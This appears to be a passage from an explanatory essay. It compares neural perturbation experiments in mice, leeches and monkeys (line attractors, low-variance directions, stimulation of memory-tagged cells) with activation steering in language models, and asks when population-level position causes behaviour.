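Jazayeri and Afraz compare the problem to studying a clock, where moving atoms at random would reveal little but turning a whole cogwheel would reveal what it does. They recommend pushing neural activity along its manifold, so that neurons keep their usual relationships, and comparing the results with pushes off the manifold. These pushes change the activity itself, whereas the 2014 perturbations changed the decoder.

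| Push | Behaviour changes selectively | Behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Along the manifold | The activity contains what controls the behaviour | The activity is a by-product, or other neurons matter too |
| Off the manifold | The same, and the off-manifold directions probably do not matter | Little follows |

An experiment on mice illustrates why we can conclude little from a failed attempt to push neural activity off the manifold. The premotor cortices on the two sides of the brain normally work together. Silencing one side did not affect how selectively neurons prepared for a movement, because the other side compensated. Silencing both sides strongly disrupted this selectivity, so the lack of effect from silencing one side did not mean that the area was unimportant.

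Even a push along the manifold may leave the wider neural population in an unfamiliar state. If experimenters change the recorded neurons' activity in a familiar pattern, the unrecorded neurons do not automatically change to match.

A leech experiment described by Humphries gives early evidence that position matters. Some neurons had very different activity during the motor patterns for swimming and crawling, but changing their activity did not affect which pattern occurred. A different neuron contributed most to the separation of the two patterns in a low-dimensional space. Suppressing it favoured swimming and exciting it favoured crawling. The population analysis identified a cell that influenced which pattern occurred, but a Sherringtonian can point out that the experimenters changed the outcome through a single cell. Humphries adds that stimulating a cell can alter activity elsewhere,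 so a change in behaviour need not come from the low-dimensional activity.

### Along a line and off it

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, had much finer control. A line attractor is a row of states in which activity tends to linger. The researchers recorded from a part of the hypothalamus involved in aggression while mice with their heads fixed in place watched another mouse attack an intruder. In a model fitted to the recordings, activity built up and persisted along a slow dimension and soon faded along a fast one.

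The researchers then removed the other mice and used light to activate five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the dimensions. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. When they targeted the slow dimension, activity climbed with successive pulses and did not return to its starting level. When they targeted the fast dimension, activity jumped and then fell back. Stimulating neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move activity along either one.

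The rate of decay explains the difference. Suppose each pulse adds 1 and the activity then decays exponentially. With a time constant of 100 seconds, within the range observed for the slow dimension, the activity left after three successive gaps is 0.82, 1.49 and 2.04. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only about 0.02 remains after each gap. In the mice, the build-up levelled off after the third pulse, so the line seems to have an end.

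In another test, the researchers first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off. The activity returned to its new position on the line, not to its original one. This is strong evidence that position on the line affects what the activity does next. There is no such evidence for behaviour, because the stimulation did not overtly change what the mice did. The lack of change is hard to interpret, since a head-fixed mouse cannot fight.

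Vinograd and colleagues call the pushes along the fast dimension "off-manifold", meaning off the line. Activity varied naturally along that dimension when an intruder arrived, so the dimension would probably lie inside the manifold as the 2014 study defined it. The experiment does not show what happens when someone forces neurons to vary together in a new way.

The experiment also supports a Sherringtonian explanation. Activating one slow-dimension neuron tended to excite others of the same kind. Across eight mice, the strength of this effect accounted for 87% of the variation in how long activity persisted. Connections among these neurons may therefore create the line. If they do, the circuit and the population space describe the same mechanism.

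### Small directions with large effects

The directions of neural activity that best reveal a decision may not be the ones that control it. In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated network to reproduce recordings of 7,884 neurons from the motor cortex of mice. The mice heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked left or right. The main model had ten dimensions, of which three tracked the task, including one that indicated the coming choice. The other seven carried little information about the task.

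Early in the wait, pushing the network along the choice dimension had little effect, because the activity drifted back. Pushing it along some of the other seven dimensions flipped the choice, even though each of these influential dimensions accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variance. A simple system with two dimensions behaves in a similar way:

next choice = 0.5 × choice + 4 × other

next other = 0.5 × other

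A push of 1 along the choice dimension shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. A push of 1 along the other dimension moves activity along the choice dimension to 4, 4 and then 3 before it fades. If the boundary between left and right choices is 2 away, only the push along the other dimension can change the decision.

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues applied the pushes to a network, not to live mice, although they cite stimulation experiments with similar results. Pushes outside all ten dimensions had no effect. This is weak evidence that only those ten matter, because the researchers had built the network's connections from them, so other activity could barely affect the choice.

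### Stimulation that changes behaviour

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) stimulated monkeys' motor cortex during reaching. According to the abstract on a University of Freiburg website, stimulation altered the reaches only to the extent that it moved neural activity within a low-dimensional subspace for the task. We would expect this if different ways of bringing activity to the same position in the subspace have the same effect, so of the experiments compared here, this one best supports the claim that position causes behaviour.

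The experiment does not fully meet Jazayeri and Afraz's standard, because the experimenters set the stimulation but did not directly set the resulting position in the subspace. The stimulation could have affected the reach without acting through that position. This explanation is less natural, though, because the separate effect would also have to produce the close match between changes in the subspace and changes in the reach.

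The abstract describes the activity during reaching as the product of a "self-contained" dynamical system. This is hard to reconcile with the findings from two men whose motor cortex seemed to receive inputs throughout a BCI movement. Arm reaching and cursor control may differ in this respect.

Experimenters can also change behaviour by stimulating cells chosen for their link to a memory. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (2025) describes mice that had learned to avoid a place where they received shocks. When researchers stimulated hippocampal neurons linked to that memory, the population activity shifted but kept a similar structure. The mice then showed avoidance in an environment where they had never been shocked. Both Hopfieldians and Sherringtonians can explain this result, because the researchers selected cells rather than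 a direction in population space.

Such experiments are sensitive to timing. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (2025) warns that the effects of stimulation can fade over trials, or even reverse when an animal's behavioural state changes. Experimenters may therefore need to adjust stimulation to the population's activity at that moment, as well as choose which neurons to target.

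The stimulation studies make it plausible that position in a population space can be a cause. They do not support leaving single neurons out of the explanation, because the experimenters still had to stimulate particular cells to change that position, and in the hypothalamus the connections between those cells helped to predict the population's activity.

### From monkeys to steering

The monkey experiments test what activity an animal can make its own neurons produce, while steering tests what happens when someone else sets the activity. Difficulty in producing a pattern therefore doesn't show that imposing it would do harm. Few people can wiggle their ears, for example, but moving someone's ear with a finger does no damage.

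Monkeys found it hard to produce patterns outside the manifold, but there is no sign that these patterns were harmful. When monkeys did learn to produce new patterns, the cursor moved towards the target faster. The decoder was linear, so it applied the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar patterns. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, and in training they received only the activations that earlier layers produced. They may therefore respond badly to an unfamiliar activation introduced by steering, even if it was easy for a researcher to create.

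The monkey results suggest the hypothesis that when a model with fixed weights has to produce the activity itself and learn from a score, familiar patterns may be easier to produce. Li and colleagues found such a tendency, but when other researchers held the words fixed, most models had little or no control, so the hypothesis is still largely untested.

The monkey results do not support the idea that steering a model works better along familiar directions, because a researcher can add any vector without the model having to learn to produce it. The case for keeping steered activations close to ordinary ones has to come from language models, where repairing unusual activations improved the text. High-variance directions also do not necessarily have the most influence. They overlapped very little with the most sensitive directions in three language models, and low-variance directions could flip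 the choice in the network fitted to mouse recordings.

Stimulation resembles steering more closely than BCI learning does, but most steering lasts longer than a pulse. Vinograd and colleagues pushed the activity briefly and watched where it went, whereas a researcher who adds a vector to every token keeps pushing for the whole reply. The nearest equivalent to a pulse is Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, in which pushing a single token was enough to produce a refusal.

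Language models also give a reason to doubt Jazayeri and Afraz's inference that, when pushing activity off the manifold changes behaviour, the activity contains what controls that behaviour. Such a push can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the earlier example with three activations. The same could happen in a brain. Jazayeri and Afraz themselves describe an experiment in which stimulating single light-sensitive cells in the eye made people see colours they had never experienced.

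In other respects, language models allow a cleaner test than brains do. Pushing the activity of 90 recorded neurons along their manifold doesn't produce the matching change in millions of unrecorded neurons, whereas a researcher can record and set every activation in a layer of a language model. The researcher could also move the layer to the same position along a chosen direction in several ways, some typical of the model's normal activity and some not, and check whether the output stays the same. If it did, position along that direction would be a good description of what controls the output. A change in the output would show that the description leaves out something the later layers use.
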